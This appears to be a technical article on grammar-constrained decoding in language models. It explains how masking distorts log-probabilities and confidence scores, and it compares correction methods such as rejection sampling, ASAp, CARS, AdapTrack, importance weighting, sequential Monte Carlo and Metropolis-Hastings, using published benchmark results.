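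Repeating the request at temperature 0.5 instead of 1 shows whether the reported values also include temperature. Halving the temperature doubles the difference between two log-probabilities, which squares the ratio between the probabilities. If the reported probabilities change from 0.67 and 0.33 to 0.80 and 0.20, they include temperature.

The test also works for other engines, such as TensorRT-LLM, SGLang and llama.cpp. PipelineRL's experience suggests that it is worth repeating after an upgrade. A setting's name isn't a reliable guide, because log-probabilities labelled "raw" can be masked.

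### Hosted services

OpenAI and Google both recommend that customers set thresholds on log-probabilities, but customers can't read the code that computes them. The absurd-labels test is therefore the most direct way to find out which log-probability a threshold applies to on a hosted model.

Some hosted models may not return log-probabilities at all when given a schema. In January 2026, a user who wanted confidence scores for classification labels reported this on OpenAI's developer forum in a post titled *GPT-5.1/5.2*, with code to reproduce it. The code sends GPT-5.1 the prompt "Hello!" twice, once without a schema and once with a JSON schema, with reasoning switched off and log-probabilities requested both times. The reply included nine log-probabilities without the schema and none with it. The user saw the same behaviour in GPT-5.2 but not in the older GPT-4.1.

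This is one user's report about models that are now about a year old, so OpenAI's current models may behave differently. A developer can check by running the same pair of requests on the model they use and counting the entries.

An empty list of log-probabilities can also make software record a confidence of 100%, because the list sums to 0 and exp(0) = 1. The company would then file every email automatically. The software should treat a missing log-probability as a failure and pass the email to a member of staff. If the model returns log-probabilities only when enforcement is off, the company can describe the schema in the prompt, validate the reply itself and retry when it is invalid. Some attempts will fail, but this avoids the distortion from masking.

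### From tokens to the confidence of a field

A server reports log-probabilities per token, but the company needs one number for the label. Suppose the reply is `{"summary": "wants a refund", "label": "refund"}`. The software can extract the label's confidence as follows:

1. Join the tokens in order and record where each one starts and ends. It is safest to count bytes, because one emoji or accented letter may be split between two tokens.
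2. Use a JSON parser that reports positions to find where the label's value starts and ends. A plain search for `refund` would find the word in the summary first. It can also fail on escaped characters, since a line break inside a JSON string appears in the text as a backslash followed by n.
3. Select every token that overlaps the value, leaving out braces, keys and other fields.
4. Add up the log-probabilities of the selected tokens and take the exponential of the sum.

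If one token contains both the opening quotation mark and the first letters of the label, its log-probability covers both, and the software can't divide it between them. The token after the value also matters when one allowed value begins with another. Suppose the schema allows both `refund` and `refund_request`, and the model writes `refund` with probability 0.9 and then the closing quotation mark with probability 0.3. The probability of the label `refund` is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, but software that stops at the last letter reports 0.9. The same applies to numbers, because 12 could still become 120 until the model writes the comma or brace that follows.

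Keys are worth including only when a field is optional, because the model can then either write the key or skip to the next one. The key's probability measures how likely the model was to include the field, which is separate from how likely it was to write the value.

The sum gives the probability of the value conditional on everything before it, including earlier fields. If the model writes a wrong summary of the email, the label may fit that summary and have a probability close to 1. A high probability for the label therefore doesn't show that the model assigned high probability to the fields the label depends on.

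Some software averages log-probabilities instead of adding them. Averaging over the value's own tokens only adjusts for length, but averaging over the whole reply inflates the score by including the forced tokens. If the label is a single token with probability c and the other n − 1 tokens are forced, the average corresponds to a confidence of c^(1/n).

| Probability of the label | Reply of 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 40 tokens |
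|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.89 |

In a reply of 40 tokens, any label with a probability above 1.5% passes the company's 90% threshold. If the schema has only two labels and the server uses greedy decoding, the chosen label always has a masked probability of at least 50%. Every email then passes if the reply has at least seven tokens, so the staff never see any of them. Adding more fixed fields to the schema raises the score further but changes nothing about the label.

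Raw log-probabilities can cause the opposite error. Suppose the model would normally start with a friendly sentence and gives the opening brace a raw probability of 0.02. Even if the label and all other tokens have probability 1, the geometric mean over a ten-token reply is only 68%. The company would send the email to its staff only because the model usually opens with a friendly sentence. Using only the value's tokens avoids both errors.

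### Recording the retained mass

The company needs both the raw and the masked log-probability of the chosen token to recover the retained mass. For `refund`, the difference is −0.71 − (−0.35) = −0.36, so the retained mass is exp(−0.36) = 0.70. One of the two numbers is always available, because vLLM's sampler includes the chosen token in its output even when it isn't among the top candidates. But a server runs in one mode at a time, and in the original runner every mode includes the grammar mask.

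The company can get the missing log-probabilities with a second pass, by appending the finished reply to the prompt and requesting log-probabilities for the prompt's tokens. The grammar doesn't affect these values, because the server masks only the tokens it is about to generate. Sending the reply as token IDs is better than sending text, which the server might split into different tokens. vLLM ignores its cache for these requests and processes the full prompt again, but it doesn't have to generate the reply again.

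Someone who can modify the server can instead compute the retained mass directly from the logits z, before the mask overwrites them:

log Z_t = log Σ_{u ∈ A_t} exp(z_u) − log Σ_u exp(z_u)

The first sum runs over the allowed tokens and the second over the whole vocabulary. In the example, they are 28.5 and 40.7, so their ratio is again 0.70. This method adds only one number per token to the log, which takes far less space than storing the mask and every log-probability. According to AWS Neuron, the mask takes about 16 kilobytes per step for Llama 3, at one bit per vocabulary token, and the full list of log-probabilities would take about half a megabyte, at four bytes each.

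The usual list of the k most likely tokens is often not enough to determine the retained mass. A masked list contains no information about it, and a raw list gives only limits. The retained mass is at least the total probability of the allowed tokens on the raw list, and at most 1 minus the total probability of the forbidden ones. For model A in the yes-or-no example, the two most likely tokens are "unclear" with 0.90 and "yes" with 0.06, so the retained mass is between 0.06 and 0.10. The true value is 0.09.

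The limits on the retained mass are much less useful if all 20 listed tokens are forbidden. If those tokens have a combined probability of 0.99, the retained mass could be 0.01 or one in a billion. In free-text fields, the problem is instead that the mask may allow thousands of tokens, most of which won't be on the list.

One answer in the vLLM forum thread *How to obtain the logprob of a specified token in a step?* suggests requesting a list of top tokens and looking up the one you want, but this fails if the token isn't on the list. Newer versions of vLLM's sampler can return log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary, or for specific tokens requested through the scoring interface. With two single-token labels, a company could request the raw probabilities of just those two tokens and add them. At least on the original runner, it would have to make this request without the grammar, because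 otherwise the sum would always be 1.

A short raw list is still worth keeping alongside the retained mass, because it shows which tokens the mask removed.

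## Corrections that learn from rejected continuations

The simplest way to sample from the grammar-conditional distribution is rejection sampling, which means generating without a mask and starting again whenever the finished output is invalid. A successful attempt produces a valid output x with probability p(x) / Z_C, which is exactly the target probability, and failed attempts don't influence later ones.

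To see why this takes 1/Z_C attempts on average, let T be the average number of attempts. We always make the first attempt. With probability 1 − Z_C it is rejected, and we then need T more attempts on average, so T = 1 + (1 − Z_C) · T, which gives T = 1/Z_C. In the example with the labels `billing` and `technical_hardware`, Z_C is 0.43, so the company needs 2.3 attempts per email on average.

The median rate of valid replies in *The Structured Output Benchmark* is 97.5%. At that rate, rejection sampling needs 1.03 attempts on average and is probably the best choice. It uses only the finished text, so it works on hosted models that don't expose their probabilities. It needs some randomness, because greedy decoding would return the same invalid reply every time.

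The number of attempts needed can become impractical when the model rarely writes valid output. Nie and colleagues put Qwen3-8B's probability of writing valid output on a balanced-brackets task at about 10⁻⁷ in one set-up and 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ in another, so a single valid output would take about 10 million or 70 million attempts on average. Longer outputs also need more attempts. Melcer and colleagues note that if every token has a probability e of breaking the constraint, an output of d tokens takes 1/(1 − e)^d attempts on average. With an error rate of 1% per token, that is 2.7 attempts for 100 tokens and 152 for 500.

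A decoder can save some work by abandoning an attempt at its first invalid token. If it restarts from the beginning, it is still doing rejection sampling. If it deletes only the invalid token and redraws until it gets an allowed one, the result is the same as local masking, because it accepts each allowed token v with probability p_t(v) / Z_t. Melcer and colleagues point out that several corrections differ mainly in how far they go back after an error. These corrections also record what they learn from each error so that later attempts can avoid it.

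### ASAp

Park and colleagues proposed the first algorithm for grammar-aligned decoding, adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures (ASAp). It keeps the mask, so every sample is valid, but it makes a prefix less likely after a sample shows that the model would usually continue it with forbidden tokens. It stores visited prefixes in a tree, each with an upper bound on the probability that the model would complete it validly, and works as follows.

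1. Set the bound to 1 for every prefix that the grammar allows and to 0 for every other prefix.
2. Draw an output token by token. After prefix s, give each token v a probability proportional to p(v | s) times the bound for sv.
3. Go back through the output from the last token to the first. At each prefix s, replace the bound with the sum of p(v | s) times the bound for sv over all tokens v.
4. Draw the next output with the new bounds.

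Step 2 applies the exact next-token rule with bounds in place of future validity. For the first output, all bounds are still 0 or 1, so ASAp does the same as local masking.

Suppose a grammar accepts only 00000 and the five-digit binary strings that start with 1. At each position, the model writes 0 with probability 0.45, 1 with probability 0.45 and something invalid with probability 0.10, and it always stops after five digits. All 17 valid strings are equally likely, so the first digit should be 0 with probability 1/17, or 5.9%. Suppose the first sample is 00000 and the second is 11111.

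| | Bound after 0 | Bound after 1 | Chance that the next output starts with 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any sample | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| After 00000 | 0.041 | 1 | 3.9% |
| After 00000 and 11111 | 0.041 | 0.826 | 4.7% |
| Exact values | 0.041 | 0.656 | 5.9% |

The first sample makes the bound after 0 exact (0.45⁴ = 0.041) because it visits the only valid string that starts with 0. ASAp now generates 0 too rarely, since the bound after 1 is still 1, as if every string starting with 1 were valid. The second sample lowers this bound, but it is still too high because most of the longer prefixes starting with 1 are unvisited and have a bound of 1.

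The order of the samples matters a lot. If 11111 had come first, the bound after 1 would have fallen to 0.826 while the bound after 0 stayed at 1. The next output would then have had a 55% chance of starting with 0, which is further from the target than the chance under local masking.

Park and colleagues prove two theorems about the bounds. The first is that the bounds never fall below the true future validity. An unvisited prefix has a bound of 1, the highest possible value, if it can be completed, and each updated bound is a weighted sum of bounds that are themselves high enough. The second is that the bounds converge to the true values as the number of samples grows, provided that the model is almost certain to stop eventually. The remaining error at a prefix is the total probability of the invalid continuations that ASAp hasn't yet found, and ASAp finds each one at least as often as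 unconstrained sampling would. Neither theorem establishes how many samples convergence takes.

The first theorem also helps with confidence scores. The bound for the empty prefix is never below Z_C, so dividing an output's raw probability by this bound never overstates its grammar-conditional probability. After the two samples above, the bound is 0.39. The raw probability of 00000 is 0.0185, so its grammar-conditional probability is at least 4.7%.

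### Slow convergence on real problems

Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples per problem from Mistral-7B with each method. For each problem, they compared an expectation computed from the samples with its target value, and added up the squared errors.

| Task | Problems | Local masking | ASAp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that edit strings | 15 | 2.259 | 1.242 |
| Programs on 4-bit numbers | 15 | 1.852 | 0.802 |
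| Parsing English sentences | 6 | 0.109 | 0.159 |

ASAp roughly halved the error on the two program-writing tasks. Park and colleagues consider six parsing problems too few for a conclusion. With a fine-tuned model, ASAp did have the lower error on four parsing problems (0.201 against 0.278).

On some problems, the KL divergence from the target barely fell over the 2,000 samples. Park and colleagues call this slow convergence the main limitation of their work. On one string problem, both methods stayed far from the target expectation, but local masking had the lower KL divergence because its bias happened to favour the most likely output.

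The effect on correct answers was mixed. On one string problem, the number of correct programs among the 2,000 samples rose from 12 with local masking to 1,588 with ASAp, but on another it fell from 1,526 to 285. Park and colleagues report 38% more correct samples on the 4-bit problems and 73% fewer on the string problems, both as geometric means. However, the counts in their table imply only about 14% fewer on the string problems, and the drop would be larger without one extreme result. ASAp did worse on eight of the 12 string problems that both methods solved. Sampling more faithfully from the model only helps if the model gives high probability to correct programs, and on some of these problems the mask's bias happened to favour the right answer.

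With fewer samples, ASAp can be less accurate than local masking alone. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports that 100 ASAp samples from Llama 3.1 8B were further from the target than local masking on one problem. Özgü and colleagues found the same on 11 of 14 grammars, with ASAp taking over five times as long per sample. A possible reason, as in the example where 11111 comes first, is that a few samples can tighten the bounds in the good part of the tree before any sample reaches the bad part.

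The tree also depends on the prompt, because it stores the model's probabilities given that prompt. The email company wants one reply per email, and each email is a new prompt, so it would only get ASAp's first sample for each email. That sample is the same as local masking.

### Exact samples from the start

In *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) keep the tree but go back to rejecting invalid outputs. Their algorithm, CARS, draws the first attempt from the unmasked model. Whether or not that attempt is valid, CARS then looks up every token the grammar forbids at each of the attempt's prefixes and removes those tokens' probability from the tree. Later attempts come from the model's distribution over everything not yet removed.

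Let R be the total probability that remains. The chance that an attempt produces a valid output x is p(x) / R. Since R is the same for all valid outputs, their relative probabilities don't change, so every accepted sample, including the first, follows the target distribution exactly. As CARS removes more invalid text, R falls towards Z_C and the acceptance rate, Z_C / R, rises.

In the label example, the first attempt produces `technical_support` 57% of the time. CARS discards it and removes its probability, which leaves R = 0.43, and every later attempt succeeds. The first accepted label is `billing` with probability 0.40 + 0.57 × (0.40 / 0.43) = 0.93, which matches the correct conditional probability, 0.40 / 0.43. CARS needs 1.57 attempts on average, compared with 2.3 for plain rejection sampling.

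ASAp learns the same thing from the same event, but by then the mask has already changed `technical_support` to `technical_hardware`, which ASAp returns as a sample. ASAp rescales the probabilities of the allowed tokens at every prefix it hasn't visited before, and this rescaling causes its bias. CARS leaves the model's probabilities unchanged at unvisited prefixes, so some of its attempts fail.

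An older method, adaptive rejection sampling, removes only the invalid prefix that an attempt reached, while CARS removes far more per attempt. In one program-writing task, Llama 3.1 8B assigned 27.7% of its first-token probability to `(set` and 8.0% to `(check`, neither of which can start a valid answer. After one attempt, CARS had removed all but one of the 128,256 tokens at that position, which the older method would have to reach one at a time.

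The table shows how many attempts Llama 3.1 8B needed per 100 valid outputs. The first three rows cover input files for testing software, which the model generated without being shown the grammar.

| Task | Plain rejection | Adaptive rejection | CARS | CARS acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON files | over 2,000 | over 2,000 | 130 | 77% |
| XML files | over 2,000 | over 2,000 | 440 | 23% |
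| SQL test scripts | over 2,000 | over 2,000 | 1,004 | 10% |
| Distinct molecules | 793 | 220 | 183 | 55% |
| Database queries | 206 | 139 | 111 | 90% |

Parys and colleagues needed only one valid database query per question, so CARS can help within a single request. Their results are also some of the better evidence that the distortion from local masking harms answers. Across 1,034 questions, 52.5% of the queries from local masking returned the right result, compared with 57.8% for CARS and 57.6% for plain rejection sampling. We would expect CARS and plain rejection sampling to score about the same if they sample from the same distribution.

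The test files had to be varied to exercise as much of the target program as possible. Files from CARS exercised about 3,230 lines of a JSON library, compared with 2,870 for files from local masking. For XML, the figures were 7,984 and 7,117.

Adding the grammar to the prompt reduced the attempts Qwen2.5 7B needed for 100 JSON files from 230 to 131 but raised Llama's from 130 to 475. For the SQL scripts with Llama, CARS failed to produce 100 valid files within 2,000 attempts, while a simpler version that corrects only the first token needed about 1,560. CARS removes everything the simpler version removes, so it should accept at least as often. Chance or a problem with the implementation may explain why it did not.

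Operations on the tree took about 4% of the running time, but memory can be a problem. The tree used 431 megabytes in the median run and 285 gigabytes in the worst. Parys and colleagues prove that the expected amount of probability removed per attempt never increases, so a user can stop updating the tree after about 100 attempts without losing much. The samples remain exact because R is then a fixed number. For the same reason, CARS can skip the grammar check wherever it is too slow, though this leads to more rejections.

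CARS works best when invalid attempts fail at the same prefixes. If the model gives the opening brace a probability of 0.02, plain rejection sampling needs 50 times as many attempts, but CARS fixes the problem after one attempt. If an error comes after free text, CARS has to rule it out again for every different text. The email company's reply has a summary followed by a label, and each attempt would probably contain a new summary, so removing `technical_support` after one summary wouldn't help with the next. Putting the label first would avoid this.

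CARS also fails when the model rarely writes valid output. Parys and colleagues tried a grammar that required every SQL test file to contain a particular timeout command, which the model was unlikely to write. CARS accepted fewer than 0.1% of 2,000 attempts. They recommend an approximate method in such cases.

### Going back part of the way

Restarting from the beginning wastes the valid part of an output. *AdapTrack* (Yongmin Li, Jia Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code completion. A programmer using version 2.0 of the PyTorch library wants the rank of a matrix. The model prefers `matrix_rank`, which that version no longer has, and its second choice is the correct `linalg.matrix_rank`, with a probability of 19%. Local masking allows `matrix` as a first token because `matrix_power` exists. It then blocks `rank`, which had 99.59% of the probability at that point, and the model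 writes `matrix_power` 58% of the time, though it had given that completion a probability of only 0.20%.

AdapTrack uses the same mask and the same kind of bounds as ASAp, but it updates the bounds during generation, after each new token. When the mask rules out `rank`, the correct probability of starting with `matrix` drops from 60.46% to 0.55%. AdapTrack then keeps `matrix` with probability 0.55 / 60.46, or about 0.9%, and otherwise goes back and draws a different first token. It applies this test at every prefix of the current text, keeping the chosen token with probability new/old or replacing it with one of the others, drawn in proportion to their updated probabilities. The more an update lowers the chosen token's probability, the more likely AdapTrack is to backtrack.

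Li and colleagues prove that AdapTrack preserves the model's probability ratios between outputs explored during decoding. This guarantee is weaker than the one for CARS, because unexplored branches still have bounds that are too high. In the label example, however, AdapTrack's first reply matches the target exactly.

Approximately Aligned Decoding, from Melcer and colleagues, samples from the unmasked model and backtracks only when it hits an error. It removes the probability of that error from its tree, then applies the acceptance rule from speculative decoding, with the distribution before the update as the draft model and the updated one as the large model. It goes through the text from the start and keeps each token with probability min(1, new/old), where new and old are the token's probabilities after and before the update. At the first rejection, it draws a replacement and continues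 from there. Removing a single error usually changes the distribution very little, so most of the text is kept.

Melcer and colleagues state that this doesn't fully preserve the distribution, because outputs that never produce an error skip the test. In the label example, the model writes `technical_hardware` directly 3% of the time, and the method returns it unchecked. Another 57% of attempts produce an error at `technical_support`. In 12% of these, the method keeps `technical` and then writes `_hardware`, which adds almost 7 percentage points to the 3%.

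| Method | Chance of `technical_hardware` in the first reply |
|---|---|
| Local masking | 60% |
| ASAp | 60% (28% in the second reply) |
| Approximately Aligned Decoding | 10% |
| AdapTrack | 7% |
| CARS | 7% |
| Plain rejection sampling | 7% |

To test AdapTrack, Li and colleagues collected 419 TensorFlow functions that version 2 of the library keeps only under a longer name. The mask was set for the version in use, but the models had no information about which version that was. With greedy decoding, Qwen2.5 Coder 7B completed 18.4% of the version 2 names correctly under local masking and 54.9% with AdapTrack. On 1,000 real files from GitHub, its score rose from 35.6% to 49.3%. These tests contain the kind of problem that AdapTrack is designed to avoid, so gains elsewhere should be smaller. On HumanEval, with a mask that enforces TypeScript's type rules, the same model improved from 64.2%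 to 69.2%.

AdapTrack called the model about 20% more often than local masking on the version 1 names and 60% more often on the version 2 names, so it needs much less computation than drawing thousands of samples with ASAp. Limiting it to going back at most eight tokens reduced its accuracy only slightly.

Li and colleagues also repeated Park and colleagues' experiment with Mistral-7B. The table gives the KL divergence of the samples from the model's unrestricted distribution, which exceeds the divergence from the target by log(1/Z_C). That amount is unknown but the same for every method, so only differences within a column are meaningful.

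| | String programs | 4-bit programs | Parsing | Binary strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local masking | 11.37 | 7.13 | 19.86 | 23.05 |
| ASAp | 12.05 | 7.76 | 19.85 | 19.87 |
| AdapTrack | 9.31 | 7.04 | 16.86 | 19.53 |

AdapTrack was closest to the target on all four tasks, though only slightly on the 4-bit programs. ASAp clearly beat local masking only on the binary strings. On both program-writing tasks it was further from the target than local masking, even with 2,000 samples, whereas Park and colleagues found that it improved on those tasks when they measured errors in expectations. ASAp's results therefore depend on the measure, and the case for using it on realistic grammars looks weak.

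Melcer and colleagues compared their method, Approximately Aligned Decoding, with local masking and with a baseline they call ASAp. Their version of ASAp starts from the unmasked model and restarts after each error, so it is actually adaptive rejection sampling, which is exact. In a simulation with three-letter strings, they banned every string starting with A except AAC. The KL divergence from the target was 0.384 for local masking, 0.154 for Approximately Aligned Decoding and 0.001 for their version of ASAp.

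The exact baseline fails when errors are very common. Melcer and colleagues asked Mistral-7B to write short texts without a given vowel, stopping generation after 2,000 model calls. Human raters scored the texts' quality from 1 to 5.

| Method | Quality | Model calls per token of output |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 4.68 | 1.0 |
| Local masking | 3.56 | 1.0 |
| Approximately Aligned Decoding | 4.52 | 4.2 |
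| Adaptive rejection sampling | 1.72 | 321 |

Local masking often produced misspelled words or replaced the banned letter with a Cyrillic one that looks the same. Adaptive rejection sampling rarely produced more than a few words, and one set of instructions for tying a tie ended after "To create". Approximately Aligned Decoding produced mostly normal prose but used about four times as much computation as local masking.

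When errors are rare, the exact method is practical and the approximate one offers less benefit. Melcer and colleagues had StarCoder2 15B write Python programs while a checker blocked calls to functions that don't exist. On the 233 tasks where the methods produced different programs, local masking solved 22.1% with 1.01 model calls per token, Approximately Aligned Decoding solved 25.9% with 1.08, and adaptive rejection sampling solved 26.1% with 1.56. Over the whole benchmark, local masking solved 30.8% and the other two each solved 31.6%.

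## Corrections by importance weighting and Markov chains

Importance weighting keeps the outputs that local masking generates and changes how much each of them counts. The importance weight of a sample x is its raw probability divided by the probability with which the decoder generates it. For local masking this gives

w(x) = p(x) / q(x) = Z_1 · Z_2 · … · Z_n

so the weight is the product of the retained masses along the sample. The exact correction factor, p*(x) / q(x), is w(x) / Z_C. Z_C is the same for every output, so it cancels when we rescale the weights to sum to 1. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, point out that these weights cost almost nothing, because the decoder already computes each Z_t when it applies the mask.

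### Ten masked replies

Suppose the company generates ten masked replies to the email in the `technical_hardware` and `billing` example, and six say `technical_hardware`. Each of those six has a weight of 0.05, the retained mass at `_hardware`, and each of the four `billing` replies has a weight of 1. The weights add up to 6 × 0.05 + 4 × 1 = 4.3. The weighted shares are 0.3 / 4.3 ≈ 0.07 for `technical_hardware` and 4 / 4.3 ≈ 0.93 for `billing`, which are the grammar-conditional probabilities.

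The average weight is 4.3 / 10 = 0.43. This equals the overall valid mass, Z_C, which is the mean weight under local masking. So although all ten replies are valid, the model would have used a valid label only 43% of the time without the mask. The company can also generate just one masked reply for each of a day's emails and average the weights to estimate the share of those emails that the model would have answered validly without the mask.

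The alternative is to generate unconstrained replies and count the valid ones. Since a weight never exceeds 1, averaging weights never has a higher variance than counting the same number of unconstrained replies. Averaging weights helps most when all valid outputs share the unlikely step. If the model gives the opening brace a probability of 0.02 and makes no other errors, every masked reply has a weight of 0.02, so a single reply gives Z_C exactly. A hundred unconstrained replies would include only about two valid ones, so the estimate would be very rough. In the label example the advantage is small, with a standard deviation per reply of 0.47 for the weights and 0.50 for counting.

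The product formula assumes that the server samples at temperature 1 without top-p. At another temperature, the software has to divide p(x) by the probability the sampler used. Top-p is a bigger problem because it makes some valid outputs impossible to generate, and weighting can't restore them.

### When a few samples dominate

The weighted shares are reliable only with enough samples. If the company generates a single reply, that reply's rescaled weight is 1 whatever its label, so the result is still `technical_hardware` 60% of the time, compared with a target of 7%. If the company generates several replies and picks one at random in proportion to their weights, it gets `technical_hardware` 38% of the time with two replies and 9% with ten.

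The effective sample size estimates how many samples drawn directly from the target would be as informative as the weighted ones:

N_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

For the ten replies, N_eff is 4.3² / (6 × 0.05² + 4 × 1²) = 4.6. The `technical_hardware` replies contribute little to the total, so the result depends almost entirely on the four `billing` replies. If all the weights were equal, N_eff would be 10.

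Weights multiply along an output, so they vary more in longer outputs. If each reply is an array of independent labels for several such emails, the effective sample size for large samples is about 46% of the actual size with one label, 10% with three and 0.04% with ten. With ten labels, the company would need about 2,300 masked replies for each effective sample. Loula and colleagues cite a general result that the number of samples needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the target and the distribution that generates the samples.

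A high effective sample size doesn't guarantee a good estimate, because it depends only on the outputs the decoder generated. There is a 0.6% chance that all ten replies are `technical_hardware`, in which case their weights are equal and N_eff is 10, even though `billing` is missing. The problem is far worse with the bracket grammar of Nie and colleagues, where local masking generates the empty string at most once in about 20,000 samples, although that string has nearly all of the target probability. Until the empty string appears, the average weight will be far below Z_C, and the problem can't be detected from the samples.

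### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) applies the weights during generation rather than after outputs are complete. It extends N partial outputs, called particles, in parallel. Each starts empty with a weight of 1, and the following steps repeat until all are complete.

1. Extend each unfinished particle by one token, drawn under the mask.
2. Multiply its weight by the retained mass at that step.
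3. Resample: draw N particles from the current ones with replacement, in proportion to their weights, and give each the average weight.

Resampling drops most particles with low weights and duplicates those with high weights. It also adds randomness, so Loula and colleagues resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold such as N/3.

Suppose eight of ten particles choose `technical` and two choose `billing`. The weights don't change at that token, because its retained mass is 1. At the next token, the mask forces `_hardware`, and the weights of the eight `technical` particles fall to 0.05. The effective sample size drops to 2.9, below the threshold of 3.3, so the algorithm resamples. The new set contains 8.3 `billing` particles on average, and every particle has a weight of 0.24. This equals the average weight before resampling, so the estimate of Z_C doesn't change.

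If the label is the last field, resampling comes too late to save much work. It helps a lot in an array of ten labels, because the algorithm can discard low-weight particles after each label, before the low weights multiply. However, resampling only copies existing particles, so it can't produce `billing` if no particle contains it, and copies of one particle all share the same beginning.

Resampling can also favour the wrong particles if their weights are not comparable. In *GrammarRL*, Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026) tried an additional score that applied only to finished outputs. Unfinished particles kept a weight of 1 while finished ones received a very low weight, so resampling removed the finished ones and the set shifted towards outputs that hit the length limit. In a pilot on translating English into sign-language glosses, BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation,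 fell from 23 to 5.

### What weighting and resampling added

Loula and colleagues compared seven methods, using ten particles for those that need them. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on writing drug-like molecules, database queries and formal goals for a planning problem, and Llama 3 70B on data science programs. Some methods also use checks that are too slow to run on every possible token, such as simulating a plan, running a partial program on a test case, or checking that a column belongs to the queried table. The table gives the expected score, in percent, of an output drawn in proportion to its weight. The score measures drug-likeness for molecules and accuracy for the other tasks.

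| Method | Goals | Molecules | Data science | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 6.3 | 13.2 | 21.3 | 53.1 |
| Local masking | 8.6 | 18.9 | | 55.9 |
| Masking and weights | 8.3 | 22.8 | | 59.7 |
| Masking, weights and resampling | 40.1 | 20.5 | | 59.6 |
| Masking and checks | 28.9 | 39.2 | | 58.1 |
| Masking, checks and weights | 25.7 | 40.4 | 34.6 | 61.8 |
| Masking, checks, weights and resampling | 41.9 | 57.7 | 40.7 | 62.0 |

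The data science task had no grammar, because the model reliably wrote valid Python without one. The weights there come only from the checks.

Importance weights added about four points on molecules and database queries without the checks, and made no real difference on goals. When the checks were included, the weights clearly helped only on database queries. Loula and colleagues call these gains modest and suggest that the bias of local masking may be less severe in such tasks than in ordinary prose. The checks contributed much more on goals and molecules, but they also change the target because they use information that the grammar lacks. For example, the check on goals uses a plan known to be correct.

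With the checks in place, resampling raised accuracy by 6 to 17 percentage points on three tasks and barely changed it on database queries. Without the checks, its effect on goals is hard to interpret. Accuracy rose from 8.3% to 40.1%, although sampling with and without resampling aims at the same distribution. With 50 particles, accuracy was 6.9% without resampling and 59.5% with it, so at least one of the methods was still far from that distribution. With a 1-billion-parameter model, resampling raised accuracy only from 3.7% to 5.2%.

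Loula and colleagues also estimated how close each method came to its target on one typical problem per task. The methods without importance weights were significantly further from the target on all four. Adding resampling significantly reduced the distance further on the goals and data science problems.

Tuccio and colleagues provide an outside test with Llama 3.2 1B and ten samples per input. Their reranking method picks the sample from which the model can best reconstruct the input. Their importance sampling method uses the same ten samples and score but adds weights that correct for masking, so the difference between the two comes mostly from the weights. Adding them raised the F1 score (in percent) from 43.0 to 44.2 on classifying research abstracts and from 48.8 to 51.1 on extracting names, both with answers in JSON. On glosses, BLEU fell from 34.6 to 30.2. Beam search with three beams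 reached an F1 score of 58.6 on names with about a third of the computation, so a user who only wants a good answer may not need weights.

### Weights without a full mask

Computing the retained mass exactly requires knowing which tokens in the vocabulary are valid. Grammar engines find these tokens quickly for regular and context-free grammars, but some constraints are ordinary programs that can only check one text at a time. Running such a program on more than 100,000 candidate tokens per step is very slow.

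Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, avoid this with a sampler that checks only the tokens it draws. It first draws a token from the raw distribution. If the token is invalid, the sampler removes it, rescales the remaining probabilities and draws again. The first valid token drawn follows the masked distribution exactly.

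To estimate the retained mass, the sampler continues in the same way until it finds a second valid token, which may be the same as the first. The estimate is

Ẑ = (1 − ψ) / (n + 1)

where ψ is the total raw probability of the tokens rejected before the first valid one, and n is the number of rejections in both rounds. After `technical`, where the model gives `_support` 0.95 and `_hardware` 0.05, there are three possibilities.

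| First round | Second round | Chance | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| `_hardware` immediately | `_hardware` immediately | 0.25% | 1 |
| `_hardware` immediately | `_support`, then `_hardware` | 4.75% | 0.5 |
| `_support`, then `_hardware` | `_hardware` immediately | 95% | 0.025 |

The estimates average 0.05, the true retained mass, although no single estimate equals it. Lipkin and colleagues prove that the estimator is unbiased in general. SMC can use such estimates in place of exact values, and the average weight is still an unbiased estimate of Z_C, but the weights are noisier.

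The sampler typically checked only two or three tokens per step. It slows down mainly when many invalid tokens each have a probability comparable to or higher than Z_t, which is rare. On a pattern-matching task with Llama 3.1 8B, the sampler averaged 0.13 seconds per output, compared with 6.91 seconds when the decoder checked the whole vocabulary.

Lipkin and colleagues then compared the fast sampler alone, which is equivalent to local masking, with SMC using five particles. All scores are percentages.

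| Task | Local masking | SMC with estimated weights |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | 18.0 | 52.8 |
| JSON documents | 78.1 | 90.3 |
| Database queries | 56.9 | 60.8 |
| Molecules | 56.8 | 56.8 |
| Pattern matching | 99.3 | 99.0 |

SMC took between 2.6 and 5 times as long. It brought no benefit on the two tasks with an exact check, one that accepts a prefix only if a valid completion exists. On the JSON task, the score is the share of documents that match the schema, and the check missed some violations until the document was complete. Much of SMC's gain there comes from discarding invalid particles. A company whose grammar engine already computes exact masks for its schema should expect a smaller gain from SMC.

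### The Metropolis-Hastings sampler

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which each state depends only on the one before it. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* uses the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm to build a chain of valid outputs that approaches the grammar-conditional distribution:

1. Generate an output x with local masking.
2. Cut x at a random position and discard everything after the cut.
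3. Regenerate the rest with local masking, which gives a proposal y.
4. Replace x with y with probability min(1, p(y) · r(x | y) / (p(x) · r(y | x))), and otherwise keep x.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times and return the current output.

Here r(y | x) is the probability of proposing y from x, summed over all the cuts that could lead to y. The rule tends to accept outputs that are more likely under the model, but corrects for local masking proposing some outputs too often. The unknown Z_C would appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels.

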